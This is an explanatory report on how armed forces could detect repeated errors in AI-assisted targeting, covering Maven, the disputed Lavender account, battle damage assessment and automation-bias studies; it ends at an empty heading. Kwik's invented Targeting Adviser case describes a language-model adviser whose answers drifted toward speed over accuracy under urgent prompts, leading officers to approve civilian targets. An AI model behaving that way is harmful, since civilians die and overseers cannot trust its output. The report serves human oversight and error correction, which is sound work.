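# Reporting and feedback channels for detecting systematic errors in AI-assisted military operations

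## Why a single unit cannot see a repeated error

### How AI enters targeting

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in targeting mainly because they have long collected more information than their staffs can read. Targeting means choosing what to attack and with which weapon, and then checking the result. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). An AI decision-support system takes in such footage along with satellite images, intercepted communications, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units. It then produces output such as a map of likely targets or a ranked list of them. Some systems only describe what is there, others predict what an adversary will do or recommend a course of action, and many do more than one of these jobs.

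Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, whereas a decision-support system leaves the choice to a person. In practice, this distinction blurs when the person approves recommendations too quickly to assess them, a worry that Nadibaidze and colleagues discuss at length. The difference still matters for finding faults. Someone using a decision-support system has read the recommendation and may remember that it looked odd. With an autonomous weapon, the first evidence of a mistake that anyone sees may be the aftermath of the attack.

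The best-known American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme to recognise objects in drone video. Its display can mark potential targets with yellow boxes and no-strike zones with blue ones. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work of such software into six functions: ingesting data, generating findings suited to each user's role, letting users build their own displays, automating parts of carrying out a decision, sharing its knowledge base among users, and connecting to older military software. Once a human approves a target, Maven sends the target data and fire order to an artillery unit, so nobody has to retype coordinates.

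By 2022, 20 people at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps were reportedly using Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. This saves a huge amount of labor, but it also leaves 1,980 fewer people who could notice that something looks wrong.

Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025, and a Pentagon official put the figure above 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). If ten systems each have their own faults, one system's wrong label may disagree with another's right one, which gives an analyst a reason to look again. A single platform produces fewer such disagreements.

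The pace of operations also makes it harder for a single unit to see a repeated error. Defense Department officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign, or about one target every three minutes (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that outsiders can rarely determine exactly what role such a system played in a given use of force, so it is unclear how much of this pace is due to the software.

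Militaries select and strike targets in a repeating cycle. In the US joint air tasking cycle, planning takes 72 hours from first guidance to the start of the day's flying. Commanders set objectives, staffs develop a prioritised list of targets, planners match each target to weapons and aircraft, and the air operations centre issues the day's orders. Crews then fly the missions, and analysts assess the results. This last stage includes battle damage assessment, which checks what a strike hit and with what effect, and its findings feed the next target list. NATO's targeting cycle also has six phases and also ends in assessment. In principle, then, the forces that use AI already have a stage at which they should discover a wrong strike.

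### Isolated and systematic errors

Some wrong strikes have one-off causes, such as a stuck fin or a tired operator swapping two digits of a grid reference, which make later strikes no more likely to go wrong. A systematic error is a mistake that recurs under the same conditions because of a shared cause in the model, its data or the way people use it. Every unit that runs the same software in the same way has the same fault, including units that have not yet encountered the conditions that trigger it.

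From inside one incident, a one-off error and a repeated one look much alike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that militaries generally lack tools to detect AI failures automatically or to warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong, and that image classifiers can attach high confidence to a wrong label. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* argues that AI systems do not fail at all. Short of hacking or a technical malfunction, it says, they produce what their code and training dictate, and the error belongs to the people who act on the output. Whether or not one accepts this view of responsibility, software that marks a farmer with a rifle as a fighter is working normally, so the error triggers no fault warning and no entry in the maintenance log.

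One source of systematic error is an edge case, a rare combination of inputs that testing missed. Kwik's 2025 paper for the Asser Institute, *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, cites an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat. Image classifiers classified the result as an elephant, while people still saw a cat. A battlefield can produce a practically endless range of such combinations, so no test programme can cover them all, and an enemy has good reason to look for the ones that testing missed.

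Stale or wrong data can produce repeated errors even when the model works perfectly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staff moving a target to the no-strike list, the register of places that forces must not attack, while planners elsewhere keep using an old copy. A shared system would probably fix the mismatched copies, as they expect, because everyone would see one current list, but it would also spread any wrong entry to everyone at once. The strike on a school at Minab in the 2026 Iran war involved a target database that a warning had not reached.

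The shared cause may also lie in how people use the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a variant in which officers assume that the software has already cross-checked everything and so do less of it themselves. Each lapse looks like one officer's carelessness, but it will recur at every headquarters where the same screen and time pressure encourage it.

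Conditions can also drift away from those in the training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) notes that models that predicted shopping trends, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. War changes habits even faster. According to press accounts relayed by Just Security, some systems in Gaza have treated regular changes of phone number, in combination with other indicators, as a sign that a person is a combatant. But civilians there often change numbers because they have lost their phones or service as a result of the fighting. If the accounts are right, more civilians fit the pattern as the fighting gets heavier.

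Which of these faults is likely depends on the product. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a facial-recognition system, whose mistakes may depend on people's appearance, with an audio-analysis tool, which may flag a regional expression that locals find harmless. A report that "the AI got it wrong" is therefore hard to match with another unit's report. To be matched, a report has to include at least the name of the system and some description of the input.

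### Two invented cases

Kwik describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, Drone, an army uses autonomous drones in a month-long operation. It has tested them extensively, including against clothing typical of the region. But a traditional pattern, viewed from one angle, makes the recognition software misclassify the wearer, and the drones kill several local civilians. Several platoons in the region report such incidents.

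In the second case, Targeting Adviser, officers analyse targets with a decision-support system, a chat program built on a large language model (AI that produces text in answer to a written prompt). After a month, a non-governmental organisation reports that many of the targets the officers approved were civilian. The officers, under pressure, had worded their prompts urgently, and the model's answers had shifted towards speed at the expense of accuracy. The model had performed reliably in tests and earlier deployments, and even its engineers had not known that it could detect urgency from the structure of a prompt.

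Kwik stipulates good faith and proper legal review in both cases, which makes them more useful than a story about negligence. In the Drone case, a platoon commander knows that a civilian is dead and that the drone worked the day before. Weapons and software often fail in isolated ways, and nobody withdraws a rifle model because one rifle jammed. The tests covered local clothing, so the commander has little reason to suspect that clothing caused the error. The drone also hasn't changed since it passed review, because the fault was there from the start. On that evidence, it is sensible to call the strike an accident, and an honest investigation of that strike alone would probably end there.

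Suppose eight platoons have each had one such incident (the number is illustrative). Together they have eight reports of dead civilians in similar dress, but each commander has seen only one.

Kwik thinks consolidated reports from several platoons would have let commanders connect the misclassifications with the local civilian population before the month ended. He doesn't think anyone in the field would have worked out the role of the textile pattern or the viewing angle, because that needs technical analysis. But knowing that the errors have something to do with local civilians is enough to change how a commander uses the drone, and Kwik's rules for responding start from the broadest plausible explanation of that kind.

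In the Targeting Adviser case, detection failed at an earlier stage. The officers had no mishaps to compare, because preparing the next attack came first and nobody made enough effort to check whether earlier strikes had hit legitimate targets. Better communication between headquarters would not have helped much, since there was nothing to communicate. Kwik proposes civilian harm tracking, the systematic recording and analysis of the deaths, injuries and damage that one's own operations cause. This would have exposed the high error rate but not its cause, the urgent wording of the officers' prompts. Such wording hardly stands out in a war, and an officer who sees only their own prompts has no calmer ones to compare them with.

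These are thought experiments, and Kwik chose the facts. In the Drone case, the victims share a visible trait, the incidents fall in one region within one month, and the platoons do report them. Real clusters will often be messier. The victims of a fault triggered by glare or poor image compression would have nothing in common that anyone would think to mention in a field report. So the case shows that pooling reports can reveal what no single unit could have known, but it doesn't show how often it would.

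### Channels, and the steps between an error and its correction

Kwik distinguishes horizontal from vertical communication. In horizontal communication, units or operators at the same level tell one another what went wrong. In the Drone case, this would let a platoon commander hold back the drones without waiting for a headquarters to reach a view. Commanders whose own drones have never misfired would also learn from these reports, because all the drones run the same algorithm and a neighbour's incident is evidence about their own.

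In vertical communication, reports first pass up from operators through commanders to a headquarters, a developer or a reviewer. A superior officer who receives every platoon's report can spot the cluster even if the platoons never speak to each other. The same reports can reopen the legal review of the system, which a platoon cannot do by itself. The headquarters can then issue a top-down warning (an alert, a restriction or a request for information) to all units using the system. A request may be the most valuable early on, when two or three reports look alike and nobody knows whether other units have seen the same thing and thought it unimportant.

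Some of the infrastructure for reporting errors exists. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so some routine reporting now runs on the platform that also supports targeting. However, a situation report is not a fault report, and the application can carry only what people choose to write in it.

Five things must happen for a repeated error to stop. Someone must notice that a strike hit the wrong target, and must report it. Others must pass the report sideways or upwards until it reaches a person who holds similar ones. That person must recognise the pattern, and somebody with authority over the system must correct the fault or restrict the system's use. In the Drone case the platoons noticed and reported the errors, but nobody brought the reports together. In the Targeting Adviser case the first step failed,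 and an outside organisation noticed the errors instead. Both systems stayed in use for a month.

Because every step must work, a chain of fairly reliable steps can still fail most of the time. If each of the five worked four times in five, independently of the others, a given incident would lead to a correction only about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Repetition helps with the early steps, because a systematic error keeps producing new incidents and each is another chance for someone to notice and report it. It can help with recognition too. A headquarters that misses the pattern in eight reports may well see it in twenty, but by then there have been at least twelve more wrong strikes.

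## How anyone learns that a strike hit the wrong target

The staff who order a strike are rarely in a good position to find out that it hit the wrong target, because they are usually far from the site and already believe that the target was a fighter or a weapons store. Evidence against that belief may come from aircraft video, investigators who visit the site, relatives, journalists, or data that the targeting software saved. It can take anywhere from minutes to years to arrive.

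### What battle damage assessment asks

Battle damage assessment exists mainly to tell a commander whether to strike again. Kwik notes that most assessments after an attack focus on whether the force achieved its military objective and rarely consider the effect on civilians. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) found the same in US practice. Khan is the reporter who obtained the US military's files on civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. In those campaigns, nobody had the routine job of looking for civilian harm after a strike, and staff often looked only once someone had alleged it, especially if planners had expected no civilians in the area.

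If planners mislabel a bakery as a weapons factory and a bomb flattens it, an analyst could compare pictures from before and after, see that the supposed factory can no longer operate, and record a success. The analyst has no instruction to check whether the building was really a weapons factory. A bomb that missed the bakery and landed in an empty field would probably get more attention, because someone would want to know what went wrong with the bomb.

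The explosion from a strike can seem to confirm a mistaken identification. In November 2016, a US special operations task force looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria, saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. It struck a truck that had left the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions, which occur when a bomb sets off stored explosives. Based on this, it got approval to strike three buildings. A review the following month found neither ammonium nitrate nor secondary explosions. The blast had reflected off a building near the truck, and the compound was probably a cotton gin.

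Mistakes about people are harder to detect than mistakes about buildings. When a force kills a civilian whom its staff had listed as a fighter, it records a dead fighter. Suppose it kills everyone on a list of 100 men, ten of whom are civilians. Its records will show 100 fighters killed, so the error rate calculated from them will be zero instead of 10 percent. It would also be zero if forty of the men were civilians. If a developer used the same records to train or test a model, the wrong labels would count as correct answers.

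Even when everyone agrees that a strike killed people, they can disagree about whether the dead were civilians. After a US strike at Baghuz in Syria in 2019, an analyst wrote on a secure chat system, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." When the strike became public two years later, Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, counted sixteen fighters and four civilians among the dead. It did not classify another sixty dead as civilians, in part because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. The ground unit that had ordered the strike also carried out the first assessment of civilian casualties.

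### Aerial video

Video is the fastest evidence. A crew can see within seconds that someone has walked into the target area, and a unit that spots possible civilian casualties in its footage can report them itself. Reviewers who replay the footage sometimes catch what the operators missed. In November 2015, US forces struck what they believed was an Islamic State fighting position in Ramadi, Iraq, after seeing someone drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Later that month, a reviewer concluded that the object was a small person, about the size of a child next to an adult.

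An aircraft's camera only shows what happens in the open while the aircraft is there. Hathaway and Khan found that footage of a strike typically lasted seconds or minutes, which is too short to show survivors climbing out of a collapsed building. Rescuers often waited before approaching because they feared a second bomb, so the footage often ended before they arrived. The footage also did not show people inside buildings and cars, under trees, or under the tarpaulins and metal sheets that shade market stalls. After a June 2016 strike on a motorcycle in Iraq, the military counted two injured civilians, both visible in the video from before the strike. Reporters on the ground found five dead and four injured, most of them in places hidden from the camera.

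In other cases the footage did not exist or nobody could find it. When the monitoring group Airwars alleged civilian deaths at a firehouse and a bakery in Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017, the military announced that it had reviewed "available information and the strike video" and found insufficient evidence. But there was no video of the firehouse strike, and heat and smoke obscured the view in the two-minute video of the bakery. An officer reviewing a February 2017 strike in Mosul at first received only a few seconds of footage and was about to reject the allegation. After several more requests the officer obtained the rest, which showed the blast hitting civilians. The officer wrote that without it the evidence would have been insufficient.

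These failures matter for AI because image-recognition software and human reviewers often rely on the same aerial footage, which makes human review a weaker check than it seems. If the camera angle leads the software to mistake a farmer's tool for a rifle, a reviewer who watches the same few seconds may well make the same mistake.

### Visiting the site

An investigator on the ground can ask who lived in a building and what they did there, compare the names of the dead with death certificates, and find out that a supposed explosives factory actually processed cotton. This is the best way to discover that a strike hit the wrong target, but it is slow and often impossible while the other side controls the area.

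The US military fought in Afghanistan for years without good evidence of this kind. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), led by Sarah Sewall of Harvard with Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses as lead analyst, was by its own account the first comprehensive examination of civilian casualties in ongoing US operations. A core team of four spent a week in Afghanistan in February 2010, and a larger group returned for several weeks in April. They analysed casualty data from the war and interviewed commanders, Afghan officials and aid organisations. They examined civilian harm at six stages, from preparing and planning an operation to assessing, responding to and learning from what happened.

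At the assessment stage, US forces struggled to get accurate, timely damage assessments for specific incidents. The team found few standards for reporting civilian casualties and little validation of the reports, and much of the data they needed did not exist. *Calibrating violence*, a later article on body counts, describes the same weakness in the earlier years of the war. Units were supposed to count dead fighters and civilians in their routine damage assessments but got little guidance on what to collect or why it mattered.

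Lewis drew the lessons together in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper from Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the US Joint Staff division that studies lessons from operations. Air attacks caused the most deaths per incident, and it was harder to establish afterwards whether they had harmed civilians. Lewis names misidentification as the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Typically, troops or aircrew saw behaviour that looked threatening, such as digging beside a military road, and later found that it was innocent. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) reports that experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification.

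In his 2013 paper, Lewis does not say how often a first assessment missed harm that a ground inquiry later found. A year later, in an analysis summarised by the blog Duck of Minerva (2014), he offered reasons why US casualty figures were so much lower than those of non-governmental organisations. The enemy was hard to tell from civilians, so forces misidentified people, and the US assessed damage from the air instead of on the ground. Together these could hide misidentification, the error that matters most here, because a misidentified person looks the same from the air before and after the strike.

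The best numbers on the gap come from Iraq and Syria. Khan used a lawsuit to obtain more than 1,300 assessments of alleged civilian casualties from air strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged just over 200 of the allegations "credible", meaning that civilian casualties were more likely than not, and about 1,100 "non-credible". Khan and colleagues at the New York Times then visited the sites of 60 incidents judged credible and about three dozen others that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. They found the exact impact area and interviewed survivors and witnesses at 35 of the sites.

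| Share of incidents | In the military's files | At sites that reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification was a factor | 4% | 17% |
| Failure to detect civilians was a factor | about 20% | 37% |
| Children were among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

The reporters also verified nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. These figures are not reliable error rates for all air strikes, because the reporters could only use sites that they could find, and a strike with many victims leaves more witnesses. Even so, the gap is widest for misidentification, where the share the reporters found on the ground is about four times the military's. We would expect this if the military's own method was especially bad at detecting that a strike had hit the wrong target.

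In more than 1,300 files, Hathaway and Khan found one case in which military officials visited a strike site to investigate the claim, and one more in which they directly interviewed survivors or witnesses. A former high-level official told Khan that her reporting had given the military its first chance to learn what it had misidentified. He explained that soldiers were not on the ground there and that the battle moved too fast for teams to follow and question the neighbours.

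### The same mistake in separate files

A force that did find its wrong strikes would still have to compare them to see which errors recur. Hathaway and Khan compared the credible assessments, which the military had apparently not done systematically, and found the same confusions repeatedly. Eight months after the "heavy object" case in Ramadi, aircrew in Manbij, Syria, saw two men fleeing a strike with a larger and a smaller object, which analysts later thought were potentially a child and an infant. In Mosul in September 2015, targeting staff treated men opening and closing a gate for cars as a sign that the Islamic State controlled a villa. The strike hit two civilian homes and killed four people. In Kabul in August 2021, operators also interpreted the opening and closing of a gate, among other ordinary actions, as part of an attack plot, and the resulting drone strike killed ten civilians.

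People who shared training, cameras and expectations made the same misreading years apart without any algorithm, and each time the file described one unfortunate event. After the strike on the cotton gin, the reviewers recommended against a full investigation because they said it would yield no new information or lessons. The task force maintained that the gin had been a legitimate target anyway, because cotton earned the Islamic State money.

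The assessment forms made comparison harder because they had no boxes for the causes of an incident, so an officer could not pull out every case of misidentification or every case of a child mistaken for an object. Many files lacked attachments, and staff had never entered some files into a formal system. Just under 12 percent of the credible incidents led to a full investigation, and only a quarter included any further review, recommendation or lesson. Units often investigated their own strikes. One special operations unit dismissed an allegation near Raqqa in a single paragraph, saying it had looked at its strikes and found no evidence of civilian casualties.

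Officials have defended the process by denying that systemic issues cause these incidents, but Lewis disagreed in an interview for PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*. He said the military's procedures and infrastructure for avoiding civilian harm contain flawed assumptions, so the same patterns recur.

The files cover only one air campaign, the reading of causes was qualitative, and Khan was comparing the military's findings with her own reporting. The published version of *“Mistakes” In War* claims only that the military learned too little during the period examined. But it looked for causes only in incidents the military had accepted as credible, so it omits any wrong strike the military wrongly dismissed and, by its own assessment, probably undercounts. Although the article is about human targeting errors and sets aside legal responsibility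 for AI, it is still the closest thing to a test of whether a modern air force notices its own repeated mistakes.

### Allegations from outside

Most of those 1,300 assessments began because Airwars submitted an allegation. The group collects reports of civilian harm from local media, social media posts and other public sources. Residents know who lived in the house next door, and they can learn of a death that no camera recorded. But they usually can't tell which aircraft dropped the bomb or why its crew chose the house, and they can't see whether software recommended it, so even a perfect list of civilian deaths would not show which of them resulted from a faulty model.

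Matching allegations to strikes was a major obstacle. The military searched its strike logs and could investigate a claim only if it found one of its own strikes at that time and place. Of the allegations it judged non-credible, it rejected more than half because it found no strike in the area. About another quarter lacked details such as a specific location or a date range of 48 hours.

But the logs contained errors. For one strike in Mosul that killed eight civilians, the logged position was more than eight kilometres away, on the other side of the city. For the cotton gin near Raqqa, the military gave Airwars the position of an empty field more than 100 kilometres from the city. One officer wrote that the log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes." The military first said that a February 2017 strike in Mosul's Al Shifa neighbourhood had not occurred, then accepted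 a second allegation about the same incident and acknowledged ten deaths.

Some allegations were rejected because reviewers lacked local knowledge. When social media posts described a strike on a funeral in the same neighbourhood, an officer searched the log for strikes on the nearest cemetery, found none and closed the file. Hathaway and Khan point out that Muslim funerals are rarely held at cemeteries. The video attached to the allegation showed the entrance of a house.

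An allegation may also take years to have any effect. In July 2017, Airwars reported a strike that had hit a home in eastern Mosul that January, and the military replied that it lacked details. The New York Times gave the military the exact location and dozens of pages of evidence before publishing an account in November. The military reopened the case in late 2018 and rejected it in 2020, saying that the coalition had taken no action in the area. Its own air force experts had earlier placed a coalition strike thirty metres from the coordinates. If a faulty model had caused that strike, targeting would have continued for three years without this evidence reaching anyone who could fix the model.

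Outside counts are often far higher than official ones. For the 2017 battle of Raqqa, the US military judged that its air and artillery strikes had more likely than not killed 178 civilians. *Civilian Casualties*, an article on a Pentagon-commissioned study by the research organisation RAND, compares this with 744 deaths that Amnesty International, Airwars and others attributed to US strikes. Part of the difference comes from different standards of proof and definitions of a civilian. Outside claims can also be wrong or dishonest, and the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* reports that adversaries make false accusations for political gain. Allegations are best treated as leads to be checked, but in Iraq and Syria they were seldom checked properly.

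### Counting harm over time

Civilian harm tracking brings these scattered reports together. Staff open a record for every allegation or self-report, try to match it to an operation, decide what probably happened and keep the result in a form that others can search and count. Tracking is valuable because the totals can show trends. For example, the Joint Civilian Casualty Study could show that casualties from air attacks in Afghanistan fell between 2009 and the first half of 2010, while casualties from "escalation of force" rose. Escalation of force covers incidents such as shootings at checkpoints, where soldiers have to decide whether an approaching driver is a threat. Soldiers at a single checkpoint could not have seen that these shootings had become the largest source of civilian casualties caused by the international force.

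The study also divided casualties by the number of troops and by the level of fighting. The total had stayed roughly constant, but the rate had fallen because there were more forces and more operations. Error counts for AI-assisted strikes would need the same adjustment. Ten wrong strikes would be a much higher error rate if the software had recommended 50 targets than if it had recommended 2,000, so a tracking office needs to know how often units used the system as well as how often something went wrong.

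Reliable figures for Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis. They required new reporting rules and a dedicated staff, including the tracking cell in Kabul. The paper therefore recommends keeping the procedures "on the shelf" so that the next operation can collect the data from the start. The Pentagon later created offices for reducing civilian harm, but Crootof writes that it has since shut them.

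Kwik concedes that tracking every attack with detailed checks may take aircraft and analysts away from other work. Militaries could instead check a random sample of strikes, on the ground or with longer surveillance, including strikes nobody has complained about. This would take much less work than checking everything, and it would give an error rate that doesn't depend on which victims have access to the internet or a journalist. As in the Targeting Adviser case, though, tracking would not reveal the cause of the errors. Finding the cause requires evidence about how people chose the targets.

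### Lavender and the ten percent figure

A disputed account from Gaza describes a force that tested its software before strikes but didn't check the results afterward. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an article in +972 Magazine about a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak had marked as many as 37,000 people. Kwik cites the article as an alleged real counterpart to his invented Targeting Adviser case, in which officers under pressure to attack did not check who they had hit.

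The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that it had identified the person's affiliation correctly in about 90 percent of cases. The army then approved its wide use. The remaining 10 percent reportedly included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

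A sample of this kind is a sensible test, and many forces may do less. However, it measures the average error, and a systematic error may affect only a small group. Suppose, for illustration, that the sample had 300 names and that civil defence workers made up 2 percent of the full list. About six of them would be in the sample. If Lavender was wrong about every civil defence worker on the list, this would add only two percentage points to the overall error rate. To find such a fault, somebody would have to sort the errors by type and then check more people of each type. The error rate may also change after the test as the war goes on.

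Abraham's sources said that after strikes, the army carried out proper damage assessment for senior targets but skipped it for the junior ones that Lavender had marked, to save time. For junior targets, they said, officers learned from the air force that the building had been hit, then moved on. If this is true, nobody was checking whether the intended man was dead, let alone whether he had been a fighter, so the army had no way of finding out whether the error rate in actual use was 5, 10 or 30 percent.

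The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' account and the military's could partly overlap, because one person might see a database with a ranking function as an aid and another might see it as a target list. But the accounts conflict on how much independent checking took place. The sample, the criteria for a correct answer and the records of later assessments are not public, so the 10 percent figure is a claim by anonymous sources about an internal test, not a measured rate of civilians among the dead.

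### What a recording can settle

If the army had kept a complete record of the system's outputs, investigators could at least establish what it had recommended and what officers did next. The best example of such a record's value dates from 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members said the aircraft had been descending towards the ship and picking up speed. One had reported a transponder signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

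The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its data on tape. When Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined the tapes, they found that the airliner had climbed steadily along a commercial route and transmitted a civilian code. They found no sign that the crew had lied. The men were under stress and already fighting Iranian gunboats, and they had apparently interpreted what they saw as the attack they expected. Without the tapes, the investigators would have had mistaken accounts from several sincere witnesses who agreed with one another.

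Crootof instead describes a case of automation bias, in which Aegis labelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter and the crew deferred to it despite hard evidence to the contrary. Fogarty's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and blamed human error. If the symbol was misleading, the remedy is to change the software, but if the crew misread a number, it is better displays and training. Aegis in 1988 was also not a learning system of the kind armies are now buying. But in either account, the correct data were on the ship before it fired the missiles, and investigators could recover them afterwards.

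Kwik proposes that designers make military AI systems log every input and the output it produced, and he compares this to the flight recorders on airliners and to Aegis. He adds that data recorded by software would be less open to subjective judgment or collusion between witnesses. The proposal looks especially useful for decision-support systems. In the Targeting Adviser case, a log would contain the officers' urgent requests. Engineers could rewrite those requests in calm language, run them again and see whether the answers changed, which they could not do with only a count of civilian deaths.

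Logs could also shorten the search for other victims of a known fault. If investigators discover that a model misreads one kind of clothing, they can look for every similar image it processed in any unit, including those that have reported nothing. To do this, they need the model version and the original input, which may be difficult to store when it is hours of drone video. A small drone may have neither the memory to save everything nor the radio link to transmit it, and an enemy who captures the drone could learn from whatever it saved.

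The main limitation of a log is that it records the model's answer but not the correct one. If a model labels a farmer as a fighter with 95 percent confidence, the log entry will look just like the entry for a real fighter. The Vincennes investigators knew a mistake had been made because an airliner with 290 people aboard had not arrived. In Gaza or Mosul, the evidence of a mistake may be one family's word that their son was a baker. Someone would have to match that claim to the right log entry by time and place, which is hard if the location in the strike record is off by eight kilometres.

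Requiring units to keep records doesn't ensure that they will. US procedures required units in Iraq and Syria to preserve strike footage, but some units lost it or would not produce it. Automatic logging should be more reliable if the data go straight to storage that the unit doesn't control, with an index that links each recommendation to any strike that followed.

Such a store would also hold the recommendations that officers rejected, which battle damage assessment never covers. If officers at five headquarters reject the same sort of target in one week, the model may have a fault that has not yet killed anyone. But unless the officer writes down the reason, an entry marked "rejected" could equally mean that the target had moved or that no aircraft was free.

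## Why operators report errors or stay silent

Other units can learn why an officer rejected a recommendation only if that officer reports it. The officer has to notice that the output is wrong, judge that the error is worth reporting, and accept the consequences of reporting it. Researchers have run experiments on whether people notice errors, including one with future army officers. Most of the evidence on what makes people willing to report comes from hospitals and civil aviation.

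### Noticing that the output is wrong

Automation bias limits reporting because operators can't report an error they have accepted as correct. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more and levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make some of them worse at catching errors. However, the sample contained very few experts, and only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI.

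In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after seeing a recommendation, sometimes wrong, that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst.

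In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public about 18 percent (15.0 to 21.3), after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

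Part of this gap may come from skill at the task. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent of the aircraft right and the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but the comparison can't show that West Point's teaching caused the gap, and Kahn and colleagues say they have not proved it.

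Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it said the adviser was still in testing. The young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is sensible, but it would not have helped in Kwik's Drone case, where the drones had the fault despite passing extensive tests. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So operators may be least likely to notice a systematic error in a system that is nearly always right.

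Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably includes many people who were already right. It may therefore make distrust look like a bigger problem than it is, compared with automation bias. The researchers counted someone as following advice only if they switched to it, so a person who already agreed with the advice would not count as following it. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which makes roughly 1,580 trials. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer.

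The experiment left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. If targeting software fails to mark a clinic as protected, the officer has no recommendation to disagree with. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a little course credit for a survey that took about 12 minutes. We don't know whether they would do as well at the end of a night shift, with a commander waiting for targets.

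### Deciding that an error is worth reporting

An officer who spots a wrong recommendation can quickly reject it and go on to the next one. Nobody has died, so it hardly seems like an incident. Safety specialists would call it a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. Suppose the software marks an ambulance depot as a military vehicle park, and an officer who knows the town rejects the recommendation. The next officer to see a similar depot marked this way may not know the town well enough to catch the error.

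Brigadier General David Francis wrote in a column for *Army Aviation* magazine that he was sending accident investigators to every combat aviation brigade to share recent near-miss findings. He hoped that "transparent, non-punitive reporting" of close calls would prevent the next fatal accident. Non-punitive reporting means that an honest report will not by itself be used to punish the person who makes it.

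Reports also take time, and armies already require many of them. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, draws on discussions with officers to describe the result. It cites a 2002 study that found company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Nobody could comply, but superiors still wanted confirmation, so officers certified training that had not taken place, and many of them did not think of this as lying.

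Some of the false reports concerned combat. One officer told Wong and Gerras that he had misreported how far a lieutenant had stood from a bomb blast. He feared that his superiors would otherwise order the lieutenant's evacuation and leave the platoon without a leader. The study relied on conversations with officers, so it can't be used to estimate how common such falsification is. It does suggest that if a headquarters required every unit to file a weekly form on AI errors, many units would probably enter "none", and the headquarters couldn't tell which units had looked.

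### Well-led units that report more errors

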